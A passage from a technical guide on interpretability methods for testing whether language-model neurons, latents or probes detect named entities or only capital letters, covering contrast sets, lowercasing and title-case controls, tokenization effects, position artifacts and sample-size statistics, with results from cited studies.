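- **Entity effect at fixed case:** EC − NC among capitalized words, and EL − NL among lowercase words.
- **Case effect at fixed entity status:** EC − EL among entities, and NC − NL among other words.
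- **Interaction:** (EC − NC) − (EL − NL), which is how much the entity effect depends on case. It equals (EC − EL) − (NC − NL), how much the case effect depends on entity status.

The activations in this table are invented, to illustrate what different detectors would produce:

| Detector | EC | EL | NC | NL | Entity effect (capital, lowercase) | Case effect (entity, other) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
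| Pure capital | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0 |
| Pure entity | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Additive, mostly entity | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Additive, mostly capital | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 0 |
| Needs both | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10 |

All five respond most strongly to capitalized names, so their top examples would look much the same. The last one is especially easy to mislabel because it fails only on lowercase names. It never fires on "Table", so a tester who checks only capitalized words will conclude that it detects entities.

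A single AUROC for entities against everything else, even with case balanced, doesn't separate these detectors well:

| Detector | AUROC, all four cells | AUROC, lowercase entities against capitalized others |
|---|---|---|
| Pure capital | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pure entity | 1 | 1 |
| Additive, mostly entity | 1 | 1 |
| Additive, mostly capital | 0.75 | 0 |
| Needs both | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Two very different detectors can both score 0.75, and a detector that is partly sensitive to case can still get a perfect score. The second column compares the two cells in which the explanations disagree. It separates the two detectors that tie at 0.75, but the case effect is still needed to tell a pure entity detector from one that mostly tracks entity status but also responds to case. That sensitivity to case may not be a fault, because "a walk with mark" is a little ambiguous, and a detector that reflects how likely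 a word is to be a name should respond more strongly when the word is capitalized.

The interaction needs careful interpretation because most neurons apply a function that flattens low values. Gurnee and colleagues give the formula max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) for a neuron that activates only when two properties are both present, where *x* and *y* are each 1 if their property is present and 0 if not. A similar cutoff at zero can also create an interaction where the input has none. In the mostly-entity mixture, for example, subtracting 5 from each value and replacing negatives with zero changes the activations from 10, 6, 4 and 0 to 5, 1, 0 and 0, which raises the interaction from 0 to 4. Where possible, the tester should also record the neuron's value before the cutoff.

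An additive pattern in a probe's results may also arise because the probe combines separate features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a model represents "red" and "triangle" separately, a probe that adds the two can seem to reveal a representation of red triangles. Similarly, a probe could add "capitalized" and "looks like a name" and seem to reveal a representation of entity status.

#### Adding name-likeness and sentence position

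The two rows of phrases above vary name-likeness, which gives eight cells. Because each word appears both as an entity and as a common noun, name-likeness can't produce the entity effect within a row. If the entity effect is large for "mark" and near zero for "biscuit", the detector probably responds only to name-like words in suitable contexts.

Testing the word both at the start and in the middle of a sentence doubles the design to 16 cells. Only the four basic cells are essential, but the others matter when someone proposes name-likeness or position as an explanation. Position can itself be a cause. In a 2024 post on explaining latents automatically, the research group EleutherAI reported that some latents in GPT-2 respond to a token's absolute position in the input. They made up less than 0.1% of the latents in any layer, but it is easy to keep the word at the same distance from the start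 of the input.

### Where to read the activation

A name often has several tokens. Morand and colleagues, in their study where models wrote out whole names, found that one model family's tokenizer split 87% of the names in the CoNLL-2003 test text into two or more tokens. The tester therefore has to choose which tokens' activations to use.

The last token of the name is usually the best default because, in a left-to-right model, it is the first token at which the whole name is available. *NER Retriever* (2025), a system that searches for entities by type, compared it with the end-of-text token. On a 0-to-1 measure of search accuracy, the last token of the name scored 0.19 and the end-of-text token scored 0.03. For features of people, such as occupation, Gurnee and colleagues read only the surname, because first names carry information about gender that a probe could use.

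Morand and colleagues conclude that models generally don't store a whole name in its last token, and averaging over the name's tokens helped their models to reproduce it. But an average hides which token caused the response, so a unit that fires only on the capital in "New" would still raise the average for "New York". Using the highest activation in the name can favor names that split into more tokens, because they have more chances of a high value, and lowercasing a name can change how it splits. Averaging over whole texts is worse, because entity status changes from word to word. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, compares average activations on two contrasting stories about the same subject, which suits a property of a whole story.

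#### Context that comes too late

EMBER's mistake over "Harry Potter" happened because left-to-right models can't use the words after a name when they compute its activations. Ewais, Hashish and Ali (2026), in *Just Pass Twice*, give a similar example about a musician, "Paris released a new album". Predicting a place at "Paris" is reasonable, so it would be unfair to count that as a detector error.

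This affects entity status as well as entity type. In "a letter to mark", the word "mark" may name a person, or it may be a verb if the phrase continues with "the anniversary". Both versions produce identical activations at "mark", so no detector could tell them apart.

There are three ways to deal with this:

- **Put the deciding context first.** "A walk with mark" does this, and it should be the standard choice. For a word at the start of a sentence, an earlier sentence can supply the context.
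- **Read a later token.** The tester can read the activation at "album", or at an identical word added to the end of every phrase. This tests whether the model has carried the information forward, which is a different claim from a response at the name itself. A negative result is hard to interpret, because the model may have kept the information elsewhere.
- **Repeat the text.** If the input contains the sentence twice, the second "Paris" comes after a full copy of the sentence. Sakata and colleagues took their activations from the second copy for this reason.

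Ewais and colleagues measured the effect of repetition in a 4-billion-parameter model they had adapted to mark names of types it hadn't been trained on. With the text repeated, its average F1 on seven collections was 70.9, compared with 55.7 for a version that read the text once. *Looking Right is Sometimes Right* (2024) had earlier given tokens access to later words by removing the restriction from some layers and training the model further. Both changes are useful for building a name-finder, but repetition complicates a contrast set. Language models have circuits that detect and continue repeated text, so they don't process the second copy like ordinary text. A tester who uses repetition should repeat every phrase in every cell and report the results for the first copy too.

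### Surface baselines

The tester should also score a surface baseline on the same items, using the same training and test words as for the probe.

When the entity and non-entity versions both contain the string "mark", a baseline that uses only that word can't score above 0.5. A second baseline should use the one or two words before it, to test whether the contexts are varied enough. If every set used "with" before the entity and "burn" before the non-entity, those words alone would separate the two perfectly.

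A probe trained on the model's input activations provides another baseline, because those activations depend only on the token. In the Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, this is true even of the first layer's neurons. The probe's accuracy shows how well the task can be done from the token alone, and only an improvement over that accuracy in later layers can come from context.

EleutherAI used a test for single latents that needs no training. They placed a token that activates the latent among 19 randomly chosen tokens and checked whether the latent still fired. Many latents in the early layers of GPT-2 did. A latent that fires equally on "mark" among random tokens and in "a walk with mark" is responding to the token, not to its entity status.

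Probes with many input dimensions also need a random baseline. When Sakata and colleagues replaced activations with random vectors, their clustering score was close to zero with few dimensions but almost perfect with very many. They reduced all activations to 20 dimensions before comparing them.

### Splitting the data by word

A probe can score well by memorizing words. If "Paris" is in both the training and test data, the probe only has to learn that this token usually has entity status.

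Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, used a control task to measure how well a probe can do by memorizing words. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever it appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognize the word itself. A probe on all 9,984 of BERT's neurons scored 96% on parts of speech and about 82% on the random labels. On semantic tags, it scored 92% on the real labels and 86% on the random ones. With only 400 selected neurons, the score for parts of speech was still 96%, but the score for random labels fell to about 64%.

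The kind of probe also affects the score. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared two kinds, each trained on a limited number of neurons. In some cases, one probe did better with randomly chosen neurons, or even those ranked least informative, than the other did with the neurons ranked best. They attribute this partly to memorization. A high score on a few selected neurons is therefore weak evidence that those neurons are more informative than others.

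The training and test data should be split by word rather than by sentence, so that no word appears in both. "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS" should count as one word, and all members of a contrast set should stay in the same split. Contexts should be split the same way, or the probe can memorize phrases such as "a walk with".

The probe's training data also affects what its score shows. Training on ordinary text and testing on contrast sets evaluates the probe as people normally build it. Training on balanced sets removes letter case as a useful cue, so a good score on new words shows that the activations contain other information about entity status. If the probe trained on ordinary text fails and the one trained on balanced sets succeeds, that would mean the information was available but the first probe relied on capitals instead.

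### Paired tests and sample size

Activations vary a lot from word to word for reasons unrelated to entity status, and comparing each word with itself removes much of this variation. The tester computes the entity effect for each word, such as "mark" or "biscuit", and checks whether these differences tend to be above zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits this because it ranks the differences by size and doesn't assume they follow a bell curve. Antverg and Belinkov used it to compare probes across the same 156 combinations of language, linguistic property and layer.

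Ma and colleagues had paired data, the same texts with and without inserted tokens, but used a test for independent samples, which probably made small effects harder to detect. But they also classified each latent by its largest effect across several ways of inserting tokens, which makes a large effect more likely to appear by chance. Their measure of effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. It is useful for contrast sets because it allows comparisons between detectors whose activations have different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

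The tester should decide in advance what size of effect would matter. Agarwal, for example, fixed 0.05 AUROC as the smallest difference worth detecting before running the main experiment. For two groups of *n* independent items each, the 95% margin of error around an AUROC of 0.5 is roughly 0.8/√*n*:

| Items in each group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.11 |
| 100 | ±0.08 |
| 250 | ±0.05 |
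| 1,000 | ±0.025 |

Gardner and colleagues estimate that 1,000 examples take one person-week to produce. That would be enough for 250 sets of four, which would give a margin of error of about ±0.05 when comparing lowercase entities with lowercase common nouns, assuming the sets are independent. If the 250 sets use only 20 words, the real margin is closer to that of 20 items, about ±0.18.

Searching for a neuron that detects entity status can also produce false positives. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied has 524,288 neurons. If none of them had anything to do with entity status, more than 5,000 would still pass a test at the 1% level by chance. The tester should therefore use one group of words to choose the neuron and another to measure its effects.

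## Lowercased names

The lowercase control keeps an entity and its context but removes the capital. "She flew to Paris" becomes "she flew to paris", and the tester compares the detector's values at the city's name in the two versions. A third phrase, "she flew to safety", puts an ordinary noun in the same place to show how low the value can be expected to be for a word that isn't an entity. This is the easiest part of a contrast set to make, because a program can lowercase any annotated text and most of the annotators' labels will still hold.

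| Response to "paris" | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as to "Paris", far above "safety" | The detector doesn't need the capital | It may respond to the word "paris", or to any name-like word, in every context |
| Weaker than to "Paris", but above "safety" | Letter case matters, and so does something else | The word may really be less certain to be a name |
| No stronger than to "safety" | The detector needs the capital | The new spelling may have confused the model itself |

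One candidate for this test is the Gemma 2 27B latent that Neuronpedia gives two labels, one for "entities and names" and one for firing on capitalized fragments of names. The latent should match the top row of the table if the first label is right and the bottom row if the second is.

The tester can lowercase only the name or the whole text. In "We saw Anna in paris last May", the writer capitalizes "Anna" and "May", so the lowercase "p" is some evidence that "paris" isn't a name. If the whole text is lowercase, the "p" is no evidence of that. A detector could reasonably respond less to "paris" in the first case than in the second, so both versions are worth testing.

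### Name-finders that lost their capitals

Most of the evidence on lowercased names comes from name-finding systems built around 2019. These are far weaker than current language models, but the experiments were well controlled. Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, trained a name-finder on the English CoNLL-2003 news text and varied only the letter case of the training and test text. Their system used activations from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. Some versions also used truecasing, in which a program restores the capitals that ordinary writing would have. The scores are F1:

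| Training text | Test text originally cased | Test text originally lowercased |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 92.5 | 34.5 |
| Lowercased, with all test text lowercased too | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| As written, plus a lowercased copy | 91.7 | 89.3 |
| Half of the sentences lowercased | 91.7 | 89.1 |
| As written, with all test text truecased | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| Truecased, with all test text truecased too | 90.3 | 90.3 |

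The ordinary system lost 58 points when the text had no capitals. The second row shows that lowercased text still contains nearly everything needed to find the names. The system failed because it had learned to rely on capitals. A probe trained on ordinary text could learn to do the same.

Training on both versions of the text gave the best average and raised F1 for finding mentions in tweets from 58.6 to 66.1. Training only on lowercased text reduced F1 to 53.1, so the capitals in tweets were still useful, even though writers used them inconsistently.

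Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan (2019), in *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition*, tested three systems on text in all lowercase and in all capitals. One was a linear model with handmade features, one was a neural network, and one added ELMo to a similar network. They trained all three on text as written:

| System | CoNLL as written | Lowercase | All capitals | OntoNotes as written | Lowercase | All capitals |
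|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.2 | 57.8 | 75.2 | 81.7 | 37.4 | 15.1 |
| Neural network | 90.8 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 87.6 | 38.9 | 15.5 |
| Network with ELMo | 92.0 | 34.8 | 71.6 | 88.7 | 66.6 | 48.9 |

The plain network found almost no names in lowercased CoNLL text. On CoNLL, putting text in all capitals hurt performance less than lowercasing it, but on OntoNotes it hurt more. A likely reason is that CoNLL includes headlines and sports tables in capitals, so the systems were trained on some all-capital text.

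A pure detector of capitals would mark nothing in lowercase text and everything in text set in capitals. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so a tester should report them separately. *Trusted Knowledge Extraction for Operations and Maintenance Intelligence* (2025) tested the entity tagger from NLTK, a widely used language toolkit, on aviation records. This older tool behaved much like a detector of capitals. It found entities only when the text was in capitals, and it labeled every one of them an organization.

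Unusual capitalization can also make a system miss names that appeared in its training text. Bodapati and colleagues' baseline network missed "OHIO" in an all-caps tweet, although its training text mentioned "Ohio" fifteen times. When they added lowercased and all-caps copies of the training text, the network recognized the name. Its F1 on CoNLL rose to 85.3 on lowercased text and 83.8 on all-caps text, while its score on ordinary text fell by only 0.4 points. Without the added copies, the network scored between 1 and 7 on lowercased Spanish, Dutch and German. Even in German, where all nouns are capitalized, a network can learn never to label a lowercase word as a name.

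#### Predicting capitals is not the same as finding names

Mayhew, Gupta and Roth (2020), in *Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining*, built a truecaser into a name-finder. The truecaser is a small network that estimates how likely each character is to be a capital, and the name-finder receives these estimates along with the characters. To make capitals mostly mark names in the truecaser's training text, the researchers changed the first word of each sentence to its most common form, lowercased titles such as "Senator" and most names of months and days, and removed sentences in which more than 20% of the words had capitals.

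With this truecaser, a name-finder trained on ordinary text scored 84.5 on lowercased CoNLL text, compared with 24.3 without it. The team also trained name-finders on lowercased text and gave them different sources of capitals:

| Source of capitals | F1 for predicting capitals | F1 for finding names |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4 |
| Truecaser trained on the CoNLL text | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| Truecaser trained on the prepared web text | 58.6 | 88.3 |
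| The original capitals | 100 | 90.4 |

The truecaser that was better at predicting capitals made the name-finder worse. Mayhew and colleagues explain that a truecaser could score well by capitalizing "I", "Mrs." and the first word of each sentence, which would do little to help find names.

The table also shows that the original capitals added only three points for a name-finder trained without them, while the one trained on ordinary text lost 66 points without them. But the size of the loss varies in ways that are hard to explain. On OntoNotes, the 2020 system fell only from 87.3 to 83.5 without capitals, while Bodapati and colleagues' similar network fell from 87.6 to 38.9. The 2020 system's word vectors ignore case, which may have helped, but they didn't prevent the large drop on CoNLL.

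### Lowercase text and current language models

Published tests of neurons, latents or probes on lowercased names appear scarce, including in 2025 and 2026. There is more evidence on how lowercase text affects models' answers. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) gave models test questions in many patterns of letter case. Seven of the models answer without first writing out their reasoning. These seven come from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families and have 1 to 14 billion parameters.

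Lowercasing the entire input barely changed these models' scores. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.5 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the largest change was 1.7 points, which appears to be a difference of two questions. On SQuAD v2, where the model finds answers in a passage, the largest change in F1 was 1.5 points.

Dillitzer and colleagues also lowercased only the answer in each passage. This is closer to the lowercase control because some of the answers are names. The largest change on SQuAD v2 was 1.3 points. Two text models that reason before answering scored below 10% on all three tests even with ordinary text, so their stable scores are not very informative.

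These models evidently handle lowercase text much better than the name-finders did. However, many of the questions don't depend on recognizing a name, and a model can often answer correctly without a neuron that fires on "paris". The results make it less likely that lowercase text disrupts the whole model, but they don't show how any one detector responds.

The nearest evidence from activations concerns neurons for particular entities. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons at the last token of the names of 200 well-known entities, in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". For each entity, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts. In Qwen2.5 7B, multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 cut a normalized score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while the score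 for Trump stayed at 0.996.

The same neuron ranked first for most respellings of Obama's name, and one neuron ranked first for "Paris" in several scripts. Some neurons can therefore respond to the same entity despite very different spellings. Yona and colleagues don't discuss lowercase separately, and the result was weaker in four models from other families, where the top neuron stayed the same in only 30% to 50% of attempts with altered names.

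Their list of neurons also suggests that some respond to a word rather than an entity. The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end with the same word, and the team read the activations at that word. Testing "madrid" would show whether the Madrid neuron also depends on the capital letter.

### When lowercasing changes the tokens

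A detector may stop responding to a lowercased name because its tokens have changed, rather than because it needs a capital. GPT-2's tokenizer, which usually makes the space before a word part of the word's first token, splits one first name in four ways:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| "Ralph" after a space | Ralph |
| "ralph" after a space | r + alph |
| "Ralph" with no space before it | R + alph |
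| "ralph" with no space before it | ral + ph |

In the middle of a sentence, "Ralph" is a single token that the model has learned as a name. The lowercase version is split into smaller tokens, the last of which is "alph", a fragment that also occurs in other words. A neuron that responds to the whole token could be inactive on the lowercase version even if it doesn't respond to capitals in general.

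Changing a word's case can also change its token without splitting the word. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives an example from Gemma 2, where "it" is token 665 and "It" is token 1165. In the same example, "string" is one token and "sTRIng" is three.

Splitting may also affect the model's performance. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally did better on inputs in which no ordinary word was split. But rare words are more likely to be split, so their difficulty could explain part of the difference.

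#### Keeping the tokens comparable

The simplest remedy is to use names that have the same number of tokens in both versions, which the tester can check by running the model's tokenizer on a list of candidates. In GPT-2, this would exclude Ralph. It also favors names that are common in lowercase text, because frequent strings generally get single tokens. A detector that passes with these names might still fail with rarer ones, so the tester should keep the names whose token counts differ and report them as a separate group.

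Common words need to be lowercased too. Changing "Table bookings" to "table bookings" shows how much a detector's response falls when a word that isn't a name loses its capital. The interaction from the previous section shows whether it falls more for names. To control for splitting, the tester can compare split names with ordinary words that also split, such as "bury", which becomes "b" and "ury" in one of the paper's examples.

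Another option is to split the capitalized name too. In GPT-2, an opening quotation mark directly before "Ralph" removes the space from the name's first token, so the name splits into "R" and "alph". Lowercase "ralph" after a space ends in the same token, so the tester can compare the activations at "alph". If the detector fires only on the capitalized version, splitting alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Quotation marks might also suggest a name, so the tester should put them around common nouns too.

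The choice of token and layer also matters. The last token of the name is still the best default, and later layers come after more of the processing that combines the name's pieces. Li and Subramani (2026) probed 25 models in *Model Internal Sleuthing* and found that information about which word a token represents is prominent in early layers and weakens with depth. *TokDrift* (2025) rewrote code in ways that changed its tokens, then compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations before and after the change, at the last token of each changed sequence. It concludes that middle-layer activations represent meaning well and could help reduce the effects of token changes.

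Both findings suggest training probes on middle layers as well as early ones. The output layer is less promising because the similarity dropped again there in *TokDrift*. Unlike a probe, a neuron or latent is fixed to one layer. If a neuron in layer 1 misses "ralph" but a probe in layer 15 detects it, the neuron is not a general detector of entity status, even though the model has the information.

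Some tokenizers avoid much of the problem. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) describes a tokenizer that stores a word's capitalization in a separate token. "Ash" becomes a marker for an initial capital followed by the same entry as "ash", and "ASH" has a marker for all capitals. Lowercasing a name removes the marker and leaves its other tokens unchanged. The markers don't cover irregular capitals, so the other tokens in a name such as "McDonald" could still change. Removing the marker also shortens the input by one token, which matters if the detector is sensitive to position.

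### When the lowercase name is an ordinary word

Lowercasing can also change the correct label. "Apple" is usually the company in business news, but "apple" is usually the fruit. "May" and "Bill" are sometimes people, but "may" and "bill" are usually ordinary words. When Mayhew and colleagues prepared the text for their 2020 truecaser, they lowercased the names of most months but not "April" and "May", because either could be a person.

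A program that lowercases annotated text will copy the label "organization" from "Apple" to "apple", even if a reader can no longer tell what the word means. If the detector then gives a low value, the error may be in the label. People should therefore label the lowercase version without seeing the original, and the tester should set aside any examples they disagree on.

Context can keep the label fixed if it comes before the name, as in "the iphone maker apple", though a somewhat lower value may still be reasonable.

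Excluding every name that is also an ordinary word would make the labels more reliable but the test easier. A detector could recognize "paris" without using the context, because the word is nearly always a name. With "bill", it has to use the context to give a high value in "her brother bill" and a low one in "her electricity bill". The tester should keep both kinds of names and report the results for each separately.

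### Checking that the model still recognizes the entity

Before attributing a miss on "paris" to the detector, the tester should check that the model can process the lowercase name. The simplest way is to ask the model the same factual question with both spellings, such as which river runs through the city. If the model answers correctly only for "Paris", the lowercase example reveals little about the detector. If it answers correctly for both and the detector responds only to "Paris", the detector is missing a name that the model can evidently use in lowercase.

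Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built a large version of this check. Their dataset, RedirectQA, uses Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative title, such as "NYT", to the main article, "The New York Times". They paired 14,672 facts with 15,888 alternative names for their subjects and changed only the name in each question, so the answer stayed the same.

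Across 13 models, answers often changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, when only the name in the question changed. Minor differences in spelling, punctuation and capitalization had the least effect, common errors had more, and abbreviations and entirely different names had the most. Pythia 12B, for instance, gave J. M. Coetzee's birthplace correctly with or without the periods in his initials. It identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back.

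RedirectQA includes 953 names with alternative capitalization and 1,005 that Wikipedia classes as capitalization errors. Nishida and colleagues group the first set with spelling variants and the second with common errors, and don't report a separate score for either. Some of these names may not be lowercase. The results make it plausible that most models would still answer questions about "paris", but a tester needs to check the particular model and names.

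The models whose training text was available were also more accurate on entities mentioned more often under any name, even after controlling for the frequency of the particular name in the question. For Pythia 12B and alternative names, this correlation was 0.15. The correlation between accuracy and the particular name's frequency was 0.06 after controlling for the entity's overall frequency. Both correlations are weak, but they suggest that a model can use some of what it learned about "Paris" when it reads "paris".

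The check should start with facts that the model gets right under the ordinary spelling, since two wrong answers reveal nothing about the effect of lowercasing. It should use several questions per entity, because a model can get a common answer such as "actor" right by luck. A question's wording can also make the test too easy by indicating what kind of entity the name refers to. "What country is paris in?" identifies "paris" as a place, perhaps more clearly than "she flew to paris" does.

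A better approach is to put the question after the phrase used to test the detector, as in "she flew to paris. the country she flew to was". The added words can't change the activation at "paris" because they come after it, so the answer and the detector's value come from the same reading of the name. If the name belongs to someone the model couldn't have learned about, as in "a walk with mark", the question can ask whether "mark" refers to a person or a thing.

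Asking a model directly whether two spellings name the same entity is less reliable. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia 12B such yes-or-no questions, its balanced accuracy, which gives the two answers equal weight, was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well as chance on spelling variants, although the models' factual answers were most consistent for these names.

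## Capital letters without names: sentence openings, title case and all-caps text

Lowercasing a name tests whether a detector needs a capital letter, but not whether a capital alone is enough to activate it. A neuron could respond to "paris" and still fire on every capitalized word, and a tester who used only lowercased names would miss this. The reverse control uses capitalized words that don't refer to an entity, such as ordinary words at the start of sentences, in headlines and in all-caps text.

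### Common words at the start of a sentence

The capital in "Tables were moved" only marks the start of the sentence. A detector of entity status should therefore score "Tables" as low as it scores "tables" in "They moved tables". If it scores "Tables" higher, it may be responding to the capital or to the word's position at the start of the sentence.

A low value on "Tables" is weaker evidence than it seems. Like the name-finder that Bikel and colleagues built, a language model could learn to ignore an initial capital on the first word of a sentence. A neuron that responded only to capitals in the middle of sentences would pass the "Tables" test and find most names in ordinary text, but it would still be a detector of letter case. The control therefore also needs a name in the opening position and another later in the sentence:

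| What the detector responds to | "Tables were moved" | "They moved tables" | "Maria was thanked" | "They thanked Maria" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any capital | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A capital after the first word | no | no | no | yes |
| The first word of a sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Entity status | no | no | yes | yes |

The columns refer to the detector's value at "tables" or "Maria". Every row has a different pattern, so these four sentences can separate the four explanations. Adding the lowercase sentence "tables were moved" separates letter case from position more directly, although it looks like a typo.

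Annotated text provides plenty of sentence-initial common words, because any first word outside an entity mention qualifies. In text without annotations, they can be found with a method from older name-finders, which checks how the same word is written elsewhere. In *An Approach to Proper Name Tagging for German*, Thielen treated the first word of a sentence as neither a name nor a noun if it also appeared in lowercase inside another sentence. In *Periods, Capitalized Words, etc*, Mikheev (2002) also used repetitions of a word within a document to interpret capitals in positions where any word would be capitalized. In English, checking for lowercase uses works for "tables" but fails for "mark", which is common in lowercase and also a first name.

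Words like "mark" make the best test items, because the same capitalized word can fill both cells:

- **Entity:** "Her brother was early. Mark waited outside."
- **Not an entity:** "The instructions were simple. Mark each box."

The word, its capital and its place in the sentence are the same, so a detector of any of these would give equal values. The earlier sentence determines whether the word is a name. It shouldn't contain the tested word, since an earlier lowercase "mark" would be a clue that the later one isn't a name.

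#### Why the position has to match

Starting the input with another sentence also avoids a problem with the first token, which can behave unusually whatever the word is. In a left-to-right model, no tokens come before it, so attention never adds information from other tokens to it (*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, 2025).

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token produces extreme activations in models from the Llama and Qwen families. The first token can attend only to itself, so it goes through the same calculation in every input. This pushes almost any token's activations in one direction, which an early layer then amplifies into extreme values in a few dimensions. When they tried every item in the vocabulary as the first token, this happened to 98.4% of them in Qwen2.5 7B, 99.65% in Llama 2 7B and 99.93% in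 Qwen3 8B. The same items rarely produced extreme values later in the input. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text.

The extreme values hide nearly everything else about the token. Before each processing step, these models rescale a token's activations to a standard overall size, so a few huge values shrink the others almost to zero. Sun and colleagues found that the rescaled activations of such tokens were nearly identical in Llama 2 7B. If "Paris" and "Tables" were each the first token of their inputs, a neuron in the middle layers would therefore receive almost the same input from both and produce almost equal values. The tester could then wrongly conclude that the neuron detects capitals.

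The opposite mistake can occur if the common words open the input and the names come later. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a linear boundary can separate first tokens from later ones after the first attention layer. A probe trained on such examples could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the first position, without any information about names or capitals.

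Some models' software adds a special start marker to every input, which makes "Tables" the second token instead of the first. The tester should check for this, because *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first token attracts unusually high attention even when it isn't a special marker. Putting another sentence before the test sentence avoids this problem with or without a marker. It also puts a space before the tested word, so GPT-2 and similar models split the word into the same tokens as in the middle of a sentence. The tester should read the activation at the word itself rather than at the period before it, because Sun and colleagues found that periods can have extreme values too.

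#### What a sentence capital tells a model

Even when both follow an earlier sentence, "Tables were moved" and "They moved tables" differ in grammar, because "Tables" is the subject of the first and "tables" is the object of the second. Two studies from 2020 suggest that this difference matters, because older language models used the capital at the start of a sentence as a clue to its grammar.

Both studies tested LSTMs, an earlier kind of neural network that processes text one word at a time. The model had to give a higher probability to the verb that agreed with the subject, as in "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs" rather than "laugh", so chance accuracy was 50%. The English test sentences were originally all lowercase. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, capitalized the first letter, and accuracy rose from 65% to 84% on sentences like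 the one about the surgeon and from 68% to 87% on sentences such as "The customer that hates the dancer laughs". Hao attributes this to "The" appearing almost only at the start of sentences, where the noun after it is likely to be the subject, while "the" can come before any noun.

Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, repeated this in four languages. They trained separate models for each language, as well as a multilingual one, and averaged the results over five training runs:

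| Language | Accuracy without the sentence capital, one-language models | Change with the capital | Change with the capital, multilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.77 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| French | 0.83 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Russian | 0.85 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| German | 0.90 | −0.01 | +0.05 |

The English and French gains came mostly from sentences that put another noun between the subject and the verb. For English sentences like the one about the customer, accuracy rose by 0.24. Hao's explanation fits the Russian result, because Russian has no word for "the" that a capital could help a model interpret. It doesn't fit the small drop in German, which does have articles. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the German model was already accurate, perhaps because German capitalizes all nouns. But the multilingual model gained as much in German as in French, so noun capitals can't be the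 whole explanation.

These models are far weaker than current ones, which probably depend less on the capital that opens a sentence. In 2026 tests by Dillitzer and colleagues, lowercasing whole inputs barely changed the scores of seven models, although the tests didn't measure grammar. The older results still show that a capital can give a model information unrelated to names. A neuron that fires on "Tables" but not "tables" might track likely subjects. A tester can check this by comparing its response to "Tables" with its response to a lowercase subject later in a sentence, as in "By noon tables were scarce".

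### Title case and headlines

Title case capitalizes nearly every content word, so capitals no longer pick out names. In the headline "Mayor Opens New Bridge in Paris", a capital-letter detector fires on "Mayor", "Opens", "New" and "Bridge" as readily as on "Paris". Unlike the sentence-initial control, title case can put capitalized common words in any position, including the end of the phrase, where the model has the most context.

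Real headlines leave out articles and often put verbs in the present tense, so comparing them with ordinary sentences changes more than the capitals. A better method is to have a program capitalize an ordinary sentence, turning "The mayor opened a new bridge in Paris" into "The Mayor Opened a New Bridge in Paris". Common nouns such as "Mayor" and "Bridge" make the best comparison with names, because title case leaves words like "a" and "in" lowercase, and a detector of capitals can still separate those from the name.

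The first word or two of a headline look like the start of an ordinary sentence, so a left-to-right model can't tell until later that the headline is in title case. A response to "Opens" is therefore more excusable than a response to a common noun at the end. Title case can also create apparent names. "New Bridge" could be a description or the name of a particular bridge, and the headline doesn't show which. As with lowercased names, someone who hasn't seen the original should check the labels.

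Capitalizing a single common word, as in "a nasty burn Mark", is risky because the capital is unexpected. A side experiment by Dillitzer and colleagues suggests how much such a word stands out. They used 500 generated sentences, each with one chosen word, such as "online" or "small". They then asked Qwen2.5 7B to name the word that had received its "primary focus":

| Letter case | How often the model named the chosen word |
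|---|---|
| As written | 12.6% |
| A capital on the chosen word only | 59.6% |
| A capital on every word | 11.4% |
| The chosen word in all capitals | 93.0% |
| The whole sentence in all capitals | 10.8% |

A model's answer to such a question shows that an unexpected capital makes an ordinary word stand out, and that the effect disappears when every word is capitalized. The answer isn't a reliable report of the model's internal processing. If a detector fires on "online" when it is the only capitalized word, it may be reacting to something unusual or emphasized.

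### German and scripts without capitals

#### German nouns

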